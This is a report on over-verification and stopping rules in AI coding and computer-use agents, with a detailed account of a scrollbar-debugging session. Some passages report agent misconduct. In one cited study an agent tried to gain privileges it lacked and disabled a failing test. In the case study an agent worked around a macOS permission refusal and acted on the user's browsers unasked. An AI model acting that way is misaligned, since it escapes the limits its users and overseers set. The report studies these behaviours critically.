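# Over-verification in AI agents: excessive effort on minor details, and when an agent should stop

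## What over-verification is

Over-verification is checking that takes more effort than its likely benefit justifies. This report covers over-verification in AI agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action based on the results of earlier ones, until it marks the task finished or something external stops it. Agents that write code or operate a computer test their work as they go, and they usually should, because first attempts are often wrong. Testing becomes over-verification when an agent continues after the answer is clear, or looks for a fault that would hardly matter.

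### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into text, so it cannot open a file or load a web page. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools for that (a command line, a file editor, perhaps a browser), adds standing instructions, and controls when the model runs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. If the model replies with a message for the user, the loop ends.

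Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which documents the harness behind the coding agent Claude Code, gives a small example. A user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports that it has fixed the bug, and the run ends because that message contains no tool request.

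So the run ends when the model stops calling tools. The basic loop doesn't check whether those three tests were the right ones, or whether another check would have been worth running. If the model had requested the tests again, the harness would have run them. Anthropic's harness has no limit on steps or spending unless a developer sets one. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance or computed during the run, under which the agent ends its work. Unless somebody adds one, when the agent stops depends on the model's own judgement.

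### Tokens, and what one more step costs

Models read and write text as tokens, which are short pieces, often a word or part of a word, that the software represents as numbers. Developers pay by the token. A model's context is everything available to it in a given call, from the standing instructions to the latest tool output. The context window is the largest number of tokens one call can hold, including the model's output.

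In the usual design, the harness resends the whole history with every call. A test log that enters the context at the tenth call is sent again with every later call until the run ends or the harness replaces older history with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The total number of tokens processed therefore grows faster than the number of calls. If a run starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000 more, the model processes about 590,000 input tokens over twenty calls and about 1.58 million over forty, which is 2.7 times as many.

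Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, add up the bill for a run of *N* calls from four kinds of token and any charge for tools. In simplified notation:

$$\text{bill} = T + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(a F_k + b S_k + c H_k + d G_k\right)$$

where, at call *k*, *F* is the number of tokens of fresh input, *S* the number that the provider stores in a cache for later calls, *H* the number that it reads back from the cache, and *G* the number that the model generates. The letters *a* to *d* are the prices of those four kinds of token, and *T* covers any charge for the tools themselves.

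When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its cached computation for that text. Bolin notes that with cache hits, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically. Providers still charge for the tokens they read from the cache, but at a discount. Anthropic charges a tenth of its ordinary input price for a cache read, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. Storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price.

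At those prices, re-reading 100,000 tokens of context for one extra check on Fable 5.1 costs two and a half cents, before counting any new input or output. The screenshot or log that the check produces then joins the context and adds to the cost of every later call. One such check costs little, but a run may contain fifty.

Measurements fit this picture, at least for long runs. In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real issues from software projects. The average issue took 3.7 million tokens, 98% of which were cache reads. On one issue, the ordinary agent needed 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens, while an agent using the researchers' planning method needed 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens. The ordinary agent therefore made about three times as many calls but used five times as many tokens,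 partly because the planning method also keeps source code out of the context. The effect is smaller on short jobs. Weinberger and Hozez, whose tasks each touch fewer than four files, estimate that tool results re-entering the context made up 4 to 12% of a run's cost.

### Checking, and too much of it

For example, a user might ask an agent to change the Send button on a contact page from grey to green. The agent changes one line in the style sheet.

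The agent then reloads the page, takes a screenshot and sees a green button. This is *verification*, which means any action an agent takes to find out whether work it has already done is correct. Searching the style sheet beforehand for the right line doesn't count, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

Now suppose the agent also opens the page in three more browsers, at five window widths each, to see whether the button is green there too. Each of the fifteen screenshots adds some evidence, but this is *over-verification*, because a plain colour almost never differs between browsers, and if it did, the user would notice and could ask for a correction in one sentence. A check should be judged by what the agent could reasonably expect before making it, so one that finds nothing may still have been well worth making. The stakes matter too. If the button charged a customer's card and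 the question was whether it worked at all, fifteen screenshots might be worth taking. An observer who has only the record of the run and doesn't know what the page is for often can't tell whether the checking was excessive.

*Redundant verification* is easier to spot. The agent rechecks a settled fact without any new evidence to cast doubt on it, for example by taking a second screenshot of a page when it has changed nothing since the first. Software can count this form because identifying it requires no guess about stakes. Weinberger and Hozez count repeated commands with no edit in between, second readings of unchanged files, and re-runs of tests that have already passed. These rules don't count any of the fifteen screenshots. They can also occasionally count a sensible action, because some tests pass or fail partly by chance and repeating them gives the agent new information. This should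 rarely happen in their benchmark, where the tasks are deterministic. Such counts probably understate how much over-verification occurs.

*Disproportionate effort* is a wider term than over-verification. It means work of any kind, whether checking, diagnosis or something else, that takes more effort than reaching the goal is worth. Suppose the green button sits one pixel too low on a page with ten visitors a month, and the user asks why. The agent builds test pages and a measuring script, and traces the problem through a third-party library. The best-known example, described by Willison (2026) in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, is largely disproportionate effort because much of the run went on finding the cause of a stray scrollbar. The run cost about $12 at list prices and ended in a two-line fix.

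### What it is easily confused with

Long reasoning before acting also makes a run more expensive, even when it adds few tool calls. A model can generate thousands of tokens comparing ways to colour a button before it opens or edits a file. Weinberger and Hozez found that runs in which the model worked out one solution and then dropped it cost about 1.9 times as much as clean runs, while the median number of tool calls rose only from seven to eight. The extra money went on generated text. Redundant checking, by contrast, added tool calls, especially repeated tests, and the model calls needed to read their results. A limit on repeated tests would therefore not reduce the long deliberation.

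Over-verification is different from widening the task. An agent that makes the Send button green and then restyles every other button on the site has changed too much, even if it checked each one only once. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, offers separate advice for each problem. A widened task shows up in the edits, whereas an agent can over-verify for an hour and still return exactly the one-line change the user wanted. The two can occur together, since every unrequested change gives the agent one more thing to check.

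The stuck loop is the hardest to distinguish from over-verification by eye, because the agent also appears to repeat the same actions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied it by breaking the environment for software repairs that agents could otherwise complete. In one case, they made the source folder read-only and gave it an owner whose permissions the agent lacked. By its fifth step, an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash had seen its edit fail, looked up the folder's owner, and been refused when it tried to change the permissions. It then had enough evidence that it needed a person with higher privileges. But it kept retrying the edit, tried to gain those privileges itself, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it reached its budget, the hard limit of 80 steps per run. Across eight model configurations, in cases that required outside help, agents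 gathered enough evidence of the obstacle in 98.6% of runs, but still continued to the limit in 33.5% of runs.

An over-verifying agent keeps checking despite good evidence that it has succeeded, much as a stuck agent keeps trying despite good evidence that it cannot succeed, so the two behaviors may well share a cause. Chen and colleagues attribute the stuck loop to training that rewards finishing tasks, but they did not test whether the same training produces surplus checks. Whatever the cause, a stuck agent should report the obstacle and ask for help, while an over-verifying agent should say that it is done.

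### Two ways to stop wrongly

Any stopping rule can make an agent stop too early or too late. A *premature stop* is declaring a task finished when it is not. For example, an agent might report that it turned a button green when the button is still grey because it edited the wrong file. *False continuation* is continuing to work on a task that is already finished and adequately supported. False continuation usually takes the form of over-verification, but an agent can also over-verify partway through a task, by exhaustively testing one small part before starting the next.

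An agent can easily avoid either error alone, by never stopping or by stopping after its first edit. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) measured both errors on the same 36 synthetic lookup and calculation tasks. Each task had one properly finished version and eight with a planted defect, such as a missing part of the answer or figures for the wrong date. A rule that accepted the agent's own signal that it was done passed 252 of the 288 defective versions and all 36 finished ones. A second language model, which reviewed the full record of each run, passed 56 of the defective versions but also withheld approval from 18 of the finished ones.

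Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Liu's method, which requires recorded support for every part of the answer, made neither error on these versions. But the tasks came with an exact list of what an answer had to contain. A request to make a page look right seldom includes such a list, so the agent or its developer has to decide which error to risk more often.

Neither cost nor success rate alone properly measures both errors, so Weinberger and Hozez use *cost per successful task*, the average cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. False continuation raises the average cost and premature stops lower the success rate, so both increase the cost per successful task. The measure includes the money spent on failed runs but leaves out any other harm they cause, so it suits a harmless page edit better than a change to a payment system.

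### Why the question became practical in 2026

When a person read each of a model's suggestions and pasted it into a file by hand, the person decided when to stop. In an agent loop, the model decides, often with nobody watching. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Sepidband and colleagues capped their SWE-bench sessions at 80 steps and 25 minutes, limits they describe as well above typical use. So ordinary runs last minutes, but if the developer has set no cap, nothing in the loop itself would prevent a run from lasting hours.

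According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 5 verifies its work without being told to, so older instructions to do a final check now lead to over-verification. This is the developer's account of its own model, and the guide gives no figures for how often over-verification happens or how much extra work it adds.

Sepidband and colleagues found that an ordinary agent running Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro used about two-thirds of its tokens after its first substantive edit, chiefly on re-reading files, inspecting the changes and running tests. The agent resolved only 43% of the issues, so many of those runs still had errors worth finding, and not all of the later work was waste. But the share is large enough to give developers a reason to ask which checks are worth running. The same team surveyed papers published or accepted in 2026 at twelve software-engineering and machine-learning venues and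 counted 27 whose central aim was to cut the tokens, cost or length of a software agent's run.

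## The scrollbar case, step by step

Simon Willison develops Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing data. On 11 June 2026 he was working on Datasette Agent, a related project with a chat feature, when he noticed a thick grey scrollbar along the bottom of an empty text box. He took a screenshot, started a fresh Claude Code session in the project's folder, and gave it the screenshot with a one-line prompt: "Look at dependencies to help figure out why there is a horizontal scrollbar here".

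He suspected that the fault lay in one of the project's dependencies (the software packages it builds on), probably Datasette itself. He asked for the cause but didn't ask for a fix, set a limit on time or money, or say which browser he was using. Then he left the computer to do a household task.

### From a screenshot to a trial fix

The session began on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The agent first worked out how to run the site on Willison's machine, using made-up values for some settings. It then opened the page in Chrome through Playwright, a tool that lets a script control a browser. Macs hide scrollbars by default, which can hide this kind of fault, so the agent changed a display setting to keep them visible in the test copy of Chrome. It also tried Playwright's versions of Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari. It couldn't reproduce the scrollbar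 in any of the three browsers.

The agent then found that the machine's default browser was Safari. The fault appeared only in the real Safari, which differs from Playwright's WebKit. This made the job harder, because the agent had no ready-made way to operate Safari or see what was in its window.

When Willison came back after a few minutes, he saw his regular Firefox open and go to the dialog, and later a Safari window open. He hadn't told the agent to use browser automation and couldn't at first see how it was doing so. The agent had written a test page with four versions of the text box. One used the project's own style rules, another added a rule that hides horizontal overflow, another turned off resizing, and the last had no styling. The agent opened this page in Safari and captured an image of the window. macOS had blocked its first method of finding a browser window because the agent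 lacked a permission, so it used another.

On the real page, the text box appears only after the user clicks or presses a key. The agent added a script that simulated the key press 1.2 seconds after the page loaded. It could then take screenshots of the box, but these don't give the exact widths of the box and its contents. So the agent wrote a small web server, ran it on the same machine, and added another script that made the page send its measurements there. The server saved them to a file for the agent to read.

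Willison later asked the agent to write up its techniques, and posted the result under his username as *Real-browser testing tricks on macOS* (simonw, 2026). It describes how the agent found the cause of the scrollbar by changing one property of the text box at a time and measuring again after each change. The contents were 648 pixels wide with the placeholder (the grey prompt shown in an empty box) and 566 without it. The placeholder was making the contents wider, which caused the scrollbar to appear.

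After the agent had built these tools, Fable hit what Willison calls "some invisible guardrail", and the session moved to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus had the full transcript and could use the same tools. It put a trial fix into the altered page, confirmed that the fix worked, and reported the solution, which took two lines of CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

Willison doesn't know what triggered the switch. Hacker News user comboy quoted a Claude Code notice that Fable 5's safety measures flag messages on most cybersecurity and biology topics, and may flag harmless messages too. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), written on the day of the release, Willison had already remarked on how often the guardrails triggered. One guess is that scripts that inspect windows and pass data between pages look like security work to an automatic filter.

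The switch limits what we can infer about either model. Fable did most of the exploring, while Opus settled on the fix and checked it. This run doesn't show when Fable would have stopped if it had continued, or whether Opus would have built the same tools if it had started the job.

### What the run cost

At list prices the session would have cost about $12.11. Willison paid nothing extra, because his $100-a-month plan included an allowance for Fable until 22 June. The estimate came from AgentsView, a program he uses to track his spending, and it covers both models. AgentsView had no prices for Fable when the model came out, so Willison had to work out how to enter them himself. The total probably also includes the write-up of techniques, which the agent produced in the same session after the debugging.

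The agent generated 68,606 output tokens, and its context held at most 113,178 tokens at any one time. The models processed many more tokens than that over the whole run, but the AgentsView summary doesn't include the total or the number of calls. It also doesn't break down the $12 cost by model or stage of work, so we can't tell how much was spent on the failed attempts in the test browsers and how much on confirming the fix.

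AgentsView put Willison's Fable use on release day at about $83 by the time he posted the figures, including $74.06 on a single project. The scrollbar session came to about a seventh of that day's total. That was an ordinary amount for him that week, though he might well have declined to spend it on a scrollbar if he had known the price beforehand.

### Diagnosis, tool-building and verification

Willison's own review of the session lists 17 steps. The table sorts them by purpose.

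| Purpose | Steps | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing or building tools | Starting the site locally; making scrollbars visible; writing the test page; trying a method of finding windows that macOS refused; finding another method; making the dialog open by itself; writing the measuring server; making the page send data to it | 8 |
| Diagnosis | Opening a Playwright Chrome session; trying Playwright's Firefox and WebKit; identifying the default browser; opening the test page in the ordinary Firefox; reaching the text box's measurements; confirming the source of the fault in Safari | 6 |
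| Fixing | Putting a trial fix into the altered page | 1 |
| Verification | Confirming that the trial fix worked | 1 |
| Reporting | Explaining how to fix the problem | 1 |

A few of these steps could go in another row. For example, the trial fix was partly a test of the diagnosis, since a wrong diagnosis would probably have left the scrollbar in place. But only one of the 17 steps is plainly verification, in the sense of checking work already done. For most of the run, the agent had no fix to check and was still trying to see the fault, although opening browsers and taking screenshots so often can look like checking.

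The list is a summary in which one entry may stand for many tool calls, so it could omit repeated checks. But neither Willison's post nor the agent's write-up describes the agent repeatedly confirming the same fix, which would count as redundant verification.

### Waste or competent debugging?

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the work was sensible. Some thought any web developer would have seen that the text box was overflowing and added a rule to hide the overflow, in a minute or less. The agent had much the same idea fairly early and used that rule on one of the four boxes on its test page. Once it could change the real page and take screenshots of it in Safari, it could have tried the rule there. If the scrollbar had disappeared, the agent would not have needed the measuring server to fix the problem.

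But Willison had asked why the scrollbar was there. Hiding it wouldn't have explained that, while the measurements did, at least in part. So calling the server wasteful assumes that he just wanted the scrollbar gone. He didn't write that, although it is a natural way to read a complaint about a glitch. Some readers also complained that the final change only hid the overflow. If they were right, the fix made little use of the diagnosis.

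The better defence is that the fault didn't appear where the agent first looked. A developer who can't reproduce a fault has no good way to test an explanation of it, and the length of the fix is a poor guide to how long the search should have taken. Other readers said they would want a junior developer to work this way, making sure the fault exists, finding a fix and then confirming that it works.

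Another scrollbar bug shows what can happen when an agent can't see the page. In Pydantic's *lies damn lies and the box model part 1*, a developer describes working with Claude Code on a page that had an extra outer scrollbar. The agent had only the code, and a written description didn't help. The developer then supplied a screenshot of a correct page, with a red arrow pointing to where the scrollbar belonged, but the agent searched in completely the wrong place. This was a different fault, so the comparison is loose, but it makes the effort Willison's agent put into seeing the page in Safari seem less odd.

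The steps that look most avoidable came near the beginning, when, according to Willison's list, the agent tried three test browsers before it worked out which browser he used by default. Looking that up first, or asking him, might have taken it straight to Safari. Most of what it built after that served a purpose, because it had to find a cause and had no user at hand to press a key or take a screenshot. Both judgments lack a proper comparison, since Willison reports one run and nobody timed a developer on the same fault.

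The agent could also have investigated much further. It traced the scrollbar to the placeholder, but neither account explains why the placeholder caused trouble only in Safari. One possibility is a browser bug. *REGRESSION(311766@main): Textareas can get unnecessary horizontal scrollbar* (Gill, 2026), a report on WebKit's public bug tracker, describes a recent change to the engine that gave text boxes a horizontal scrollbar even when nothing overflowed. WebKit's developers committed a fix the same day, 8 May, about a month before Willison's session. The symptom is similar, but Willison and the agent's write-up don't mention this bug, and the two may be unrelated. An agent seeking a complete explanation might have compared versions of Safari and searched the tracker. According to both accounts, this one stopped once it had a cause it could act on and a fix that worked.

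### Side effects and the security worry

The agent did several things on Willison's computer that he hadn't asked for. It opened windows in his everyday browsers, searched the list of windows on his screen, and ran servers in the background. Its screenshot of the Safari test page also showed his open tabs. It changed the scrollbar display setting in the test copy of Chrome, though Willison says it later restored the setting.

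The two accounts differ on whether the agent changed Datasette's own files. Willison writes that it edited Datasette's templates, the files the site uses to build its pages. The simonw write-up describes edits to throwaway copies in a temporary folder that left the project's real files unchanged. Both could be true if the agent copied a template and edited the copy, but the write-up is the agent's own account of its conduct, so it can't settle the matter. The write-up also lists commands for stopping the servers and restoring any changed display settings, but this doesn't prove that the agent ran them all.

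Willison reports no damage, but he was alarmed by how much the agent could do. He was running it outside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and services a program can reach, and he points out that a coding agent can do anything its user could do by typing commands. He particularly fears prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as source code or a discussion thread. An agent that followed such instructions as persistently as this one worked on the scrollbar could send private data to the attacker. He grants that a more capable model may be more suspicious of malicious instructions, but thinks it could also do far more harm if it followed them.

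When macOS refused it a permission, the agent looked for another way to get the information, much as Chen and colleagues' agents looked for ways around a read-only folder. Their agents failed, but this one succeeded, and the result was nothing worse than a picture of a test page. Still, macOS had blocked only one way of getting the information, and an agent with a command line may have several. Someone who wants to keep an agent away from their browser windows would need to block access to the windows themselves, for example by running the agent on a separate machine.

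## How agents check appearance, and why the checking can go on

An agent that has changed a web page can't tell from the code alone how the page looks. Anthropic's teaching material for developers describes the usual remedy, which is to have the agent check its work with screenshots. The developer gives the agent a browser or screenshot tool and a mock-up (a picture of the intended design). The agent writes the code, loads the page in a browser, takes a screenshot, compares it with the mock-up, adjusts the code and repeats the process. According to the material, two or three rounds are normal, and each should improve the result.

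### Where the loop can go wrong

The same code can look different on different machines. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points to browser defaults, font fallback and screen scaling. Each browser has its own default styles for elements such as buttons and margins. A browser that lacks the requested font uses another, and if its letters are wider, a word may move onto the next line. Screens also differ in how many physical pixels they use for each pixel in the code. An agent may therefore miss a fault that the user sees, as happened at first in the scrollbar run.

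A screenshot also records only a single moment. If the agent takes it before a font has loaded, or halfway through an animation, it may show a fault that is gone half a second later, and an agent that tries to fix that fault will be changing correct code. The screenshot also misses anything that appears only after a click. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) built an automatic version of the loop and avoided this problem by telling the model to leave out pop-ups and put all the content in view at once, but an agent working on somebody's existing site can't do that.

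Software often shrinks a large screenshot before passing it to the model. If the software halves the width and height, each new pixel blends four old ones, and a black line one pixel thick on a white page turns mid-grey. Shrinking the screenshot further makes the line paler. The agent can take a closer screenshot of one area, but that adds another image to its context.

Models misread small features even in sharp images. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, used models to check agents' work on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. In one task, the agent and its checker both miscounted the items in an image. In another, the checker missed a wrong count of red keys. It also missed that a comment had been posted in the wrong place, which it could have caught only by seeing which small button the agent had clicked. Models can also misread colours.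 A developer at Pydantic gave Claude clear screenshots of some teal-green text, and Claude described the text as pink or magenta. When the developer objected, Claude withdrew the answer at once and suggested trusting the developer's eyes instead, but an agent working alone has nobody to point out such a mistake.

### Pass, fail and close enough

A unit test runs a small piece of code and compares the result with an expected value. If a function should return 42 and does, the test passes and normally doesn't need to run again until the code changes. Pydantic's developer contrasts this with judging a page's appearance, which depends on how the page looked before, how it should look after the change, and taste.

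Anthropic's material advises developers to set a target that the agent can check without asking them, such as "All tests in test_status.py pass" or "the screenshot matches the attached mock". The test file defines what counts as passing, but the screenshot target doesn't specify how close the match has to be. An agent that treats every visible difference as a defect may therefore keep finding defects indefinitely.

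Visual regression testing deals with this by fixing a tolerance in advance. The testing tool compares a new screenshot with an approved picture and passes it if the difference is small enough. A simple version, for a page in shades of grey, has two settings:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|p_i - q_i| > t\,\big], \qquad \text{pass if } D \le m$$

Here *n* is the number of pixels, and *p* and *q* are the brightness of the same pixel in the two pictures, on a scale from 0 to 255. The bracket equals 1 when *p* and *q* differ by more than *t* levels and 0 otherwise, so *D* is the share of pixels that have changed noticeably. The largest share the developer will accept is *m*.

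Suppose an agent is building a page from a mock-up 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high, or 800,000 pixels in all. The design program and the browser smooth the edges of letters differently, so 4,000 pixels differ by up to 20 levels even when the agent has built the page correctly. If the developer requires an exact match, the allowed difference per pixel (*t*) and the allowed share of differing pixels (*m*) are both zero. The share of pixels that differ by more than *t* (*D*) is then 0.5%, and the page fails. It will fail after every revision, because the agent can't change how the browser smooths letters by editing the style sheet. If the developer sets *t* to 30 levels and *m* to 0.1%, *D* falls to zero and the page passes on the first comparison.

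The same settings still catch a stray scrollbar. A bar 400 pixels long and 15 thick, 60 levels darker than the page behind it, changes 6,000 pixels, or 0.75% of the page. But they would not detect a missing black line under the heading, 300 pixels long and one pixel thick, because its absence changes less than 0.04% of the page. If the line matters, the developer can compare the heading on its own. The missing line is 2.5% of an area of 300 by 40 pixels, so the check correctly fails.

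A perceptual tolerance is meant to measure what a person would notice instead of counting pixels. For example, it may compare patterns in small patches, so that a page shifted down by one pixel doesn't fail at every letter. Such measures can be too loose. Yang and colleagues tried CLIP, a model that can score how similar two pictures are in general content, and found that it often gave similar scores to pages with substantially different layouts. When they used the CLIP score as the reward in training, the model wrote worse pages than before.

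### What each round of revision adds

A developer who hasn't set a tolerance might allow a fixed number of rounds, such as three. Whether that is enough depends on how much each round improves the page. Sansford and colleagues tested this on 600 web page requests from real users. In one version of their experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each page, criticised a screenshot of it, turned the criticism into advice about the code, and rewrote the page. An AI judge then scored the page out of ten for its appearance, its code and how well it met the request.

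| Version | Average score | Gain from this round | Total tokens | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 7.584 | – | 6,446 | – |
| After round 1 | 7.958 | 0.374 | 37,642 | 31,196 |
| After round 2 | 8.021 | 0.063 | 80,472 | 42,830 |
| After round 3 | 8.048 | 0.027 | 131,550 | 51,078 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The third round used about 23 times as many tokens per point gained as the first, and its gain is smaller than the margin of error on either average. Looking at the page did matter, since a smaller model's score rose by 6.2% after one round with the visual critic, compared with 1.5% when it revised its code without criticism.

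Keeping the best-scoring version of each page instead of the latest raised the average score to 8.402. Some pages' scores therefore fell between rounds, and an agent that always hands over its last version will sometimes hand over a worse one. Part of the rise is probably luck, because the same judge chose the best versions and scored them, and the highest of four slightly random scores tends to be too high. The judge agreed with human voters on 69.5% of 200 pairs of pages and disagreed on 22%, with ties on the rest.

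The critic is instructed to write a comprehensive critique with suggestions for improvement, but not to judge whether the page is already good enough. The loop ends only because the researchers fixed the number of rounds. An agent that critiques its own work this way, with no limit on rounds, will nearly always find something else to do.

More rounds can also make a good page worse. In *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models copy web pages from screenshots and then revise their own copies 15 times. An AI judge scored each copy out of 100. On a set of real pages, GPT-5.4 was 2.15 points above its first draft by the second round but 0.20 below it at the end. On Design2Code, an easier and widely used set, it gained 0.76 points in the first round but finished 1.82 below its first draft. GPT-5.2's average score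 on Design2Code was below that of its first drafts after every round.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call visual repair coupling. The parts of a page depend on one another, so changing one rule can move or resize things elsewhere. In one example, a model tried to correct the position of a grey bar but spoiled the scale of the page, the length of the bar and the background colour of another box. Each repair can therefore create new faults for the agent to find, which is one way that checking appearance can continue without improving the page.

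Their remedy is to pick one fault per round and keep a list of the faults already chosen. On Design2Code, GPT-5.4 started at 86.9 and after ten rounds scored 87.8 with this method and 85.8 without it. The method gave a better final score in 15 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average improvement across all 18 was 1.2 points. That is a modest gain for ten rounds of work, but it suggests that the damage comes partly from trying to repair too much at once.

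Poor first drafts leave more room for improvement. In the same experiments, a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-32B, improved from 78.0 to 84.4 over ten ordinary rounds on the hard part of Design2Code. The difficulty of the page also matters. Yang and colleagues trained a model to revise its own pages, and its score on real web pages rose from 66 to 74 between the first round and the fifth. On simpler, artificial pages, it reached 97 in the second round and stayed there in the third.

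Scores levelled off early in two other systems. In *VisRefiner* (2026), a model trained to learn from visual differences scored 92.0 on its first draft, 92.9 after three revisions and 92.6 after five. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had models write small browser games, and a second model played each game and reported its weaknesses. The ordinary model's average score peaked at 75.2 after the second of three rounds. A version with extra training scored 75.3 on its first draft, about the same as the ordinary model after two rounds of checking.

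A rule that stops an agent as soon as a round brings no improvement can stop it too early. In *GameAnything* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash built games and then revised them. The first round of revision added only 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so an agent following this rule would have missed nearly all of the 14.8 points gained over three rounds. Those rounds were still poor value, because they brought the model to 50.0 points at $1.90 a game, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 on its first attempt for $0.26. A developer whose agent needs many rounds may do better to change the model than to adjust the stopping rule.

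### When a model decides whether the work is done

Many of these systems rely on a model to judge a picture, and such models are known to approve faulty work, a tendency Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. They gave models the records of about 1,300 agent runs, with screenshots, and asked whether each run had succeeded. The runs came from VisualWebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 94% of the successful runs but caught only 55% of the failures. GPT-5 did best, catching 78% of failures. The bias persisted when the checker and the agent came from different developers, and taking a majority vote over several answers barely reduced it.

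They reduced it by having the checker work in two steps. The checker first sees only the request and the opening screenshot, and describes how someone would normally do such a task. It then judges the run against that description. With this change, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 76% of failures but accepted only 88% of successes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The stronger ones generally caught more failures, so current models may well do better.

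Agreement bias makes a checker approve work too readily, so the agent stops too soon, which looks like the opposite of over-verification. The bias also limits what frequent checking can achieve. Andrade and colleagues compared two checkers. One stepped in only when the agent said it was finished, and the other also looked at the work every five steps. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed.

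| Checker | OSWorld, end only | OSWorld, every 5 steps | VisualWebArena, end only | VisualWebArena, every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.4 | 24.3 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Two-part | 24.9 | 26.5 | 54.0 | 54.9 |

With no checker, the agents completed 21.7% of the OSWorld tasks and 45.0% of the VisualWebArena tasks. On VisualWebArena, improving the checker added about eight percentage points, and checking more often added less than one. On OSWorld, the two changes helped about equally. Agents there can do things that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file, so an early warning is more useful. But all the gains from more frequent checks are small. A difference of 0.9 points on OSWorld is about three of its 369 tasks.

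A stricter checker also creates unnecessary work. In one VisualWebArena task, the agent gave the right answer after clicking on the first product it saw. The checker prompted it to search for the product, and it gave the same answer. The checker then prompted it to open the product's page, although the details were already visible, and it gave the same answer a third time. Andrade and colleagues rightly note that searching is the more reliable habit, but they also describe the last step as arguably unnecessary.

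The two-part checker wrongly rejected correct work in 7.4% of VisualWebArena tasks. In most of these the agent still succeeded after extra work, but in 0.8% of all tasks it went on to fail. In one such failure, the user would have accepted an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the checker required the cheapest option across both, and the agent ran out of steps trying to find it. But the checker's rejections also rescued about 10% of tasks that would otherwise have failed. The checker is therefore worth using if the only concern is finishing tasks, though the agent and checker together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

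Sometimes an agent keeps looking even though no checker requires it to. In *Browser_subagent getting stuck in a screenshot loop on static pages*, an undated post on Google's forum for AI developers, a user describes a browser agent that kept taking screenshots of an unchanged page until it used up its tokens or reached a time limit. This verification was redundant, and because the screenshots were identical to the last bit, software could detect it by comparing the image files. The post is one user's account, with no log and no explanation of the cause, so it shows at most that such loops can happen.

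### A scrollbar that deserved an hour

Small visual faults can still matter. A developer spent about an hour with Claude Code tracking down the extra scrollbar on Pydantic's page, and the cause affected more than that page.

Screenshots hadn't helped the agent, so the developer measured the page in the browser. The visible area and the body of the page were both 584 pixels high, but the browser was treating the whole document as 1,440 pixels high. Claude suggested listing every element that extended beyond the visible area. The long list included a checkbox near the bottom of a form and the hidden input field that came with it.

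The layout had a container that was supposed to hide anything that overflowed it. In CSS, however, such a container doesn't cut off an absolutely positioned element unless the container has a position setting of its own. This one had none, so the hidden fields overflowed it and stretched the document. Every page with this checkbox had the same fields. Only this form was long enough for them to produce a scrollbar, but any of the other pages could have shown the same fault if it had grown.

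Claude proposed hiding the overflow on the whole document. That would have removed the scrollbar, and a screenshot would have matched the intended design within any tolerance. The developer refused because the fix would have left an unexplained rule in the code that nobody would dare to remove. Another ten minutes of searching revealed the real cause, and adding one word, "relative", to the container fixed it.

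The measurements also suggest a better check than a screenshot. A test that compares the document's height with the height of the visible area returns pass or fail, so an agent could run it once and stop. It should also have caught the fix that merely hid the scrollbar, because browsers normally include hidden overflow in the document height they report.

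## What triggers redundant checking, and what it costs

Agents sometimes run a pass-or-fail test again after it has passed, or look for another way to confirm the same result. Weinberger and Hozez measured how often this happens and what resources it uses on 24 small coding tasks, each with tests.

In one task, a function wrongly returned the discount instead of the discounted price. The prompt gave the file to change, an example of the correct result and the command for running the tests, and ended with an instruction to stop when the tests passed. Weinberger and Hozez scored the agent's work using further tests that it couldn't access.

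Weinberger and Hozez ran the tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and six open-weight models in two harnesses, Claude Code and PI.DEV, which has far fewer tools and shorter standing instructions. They prepared 18 versions of the prompt, several of which added one instruction, such as to think very deeply or to be certain of the result. The benchmark produced 4,644 valid runs. They fixed their hypotheses and measures before looking at any results, and repeated the main prompt comparisons on eight tasks they had set aside.

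### How a judge counted redundant checks

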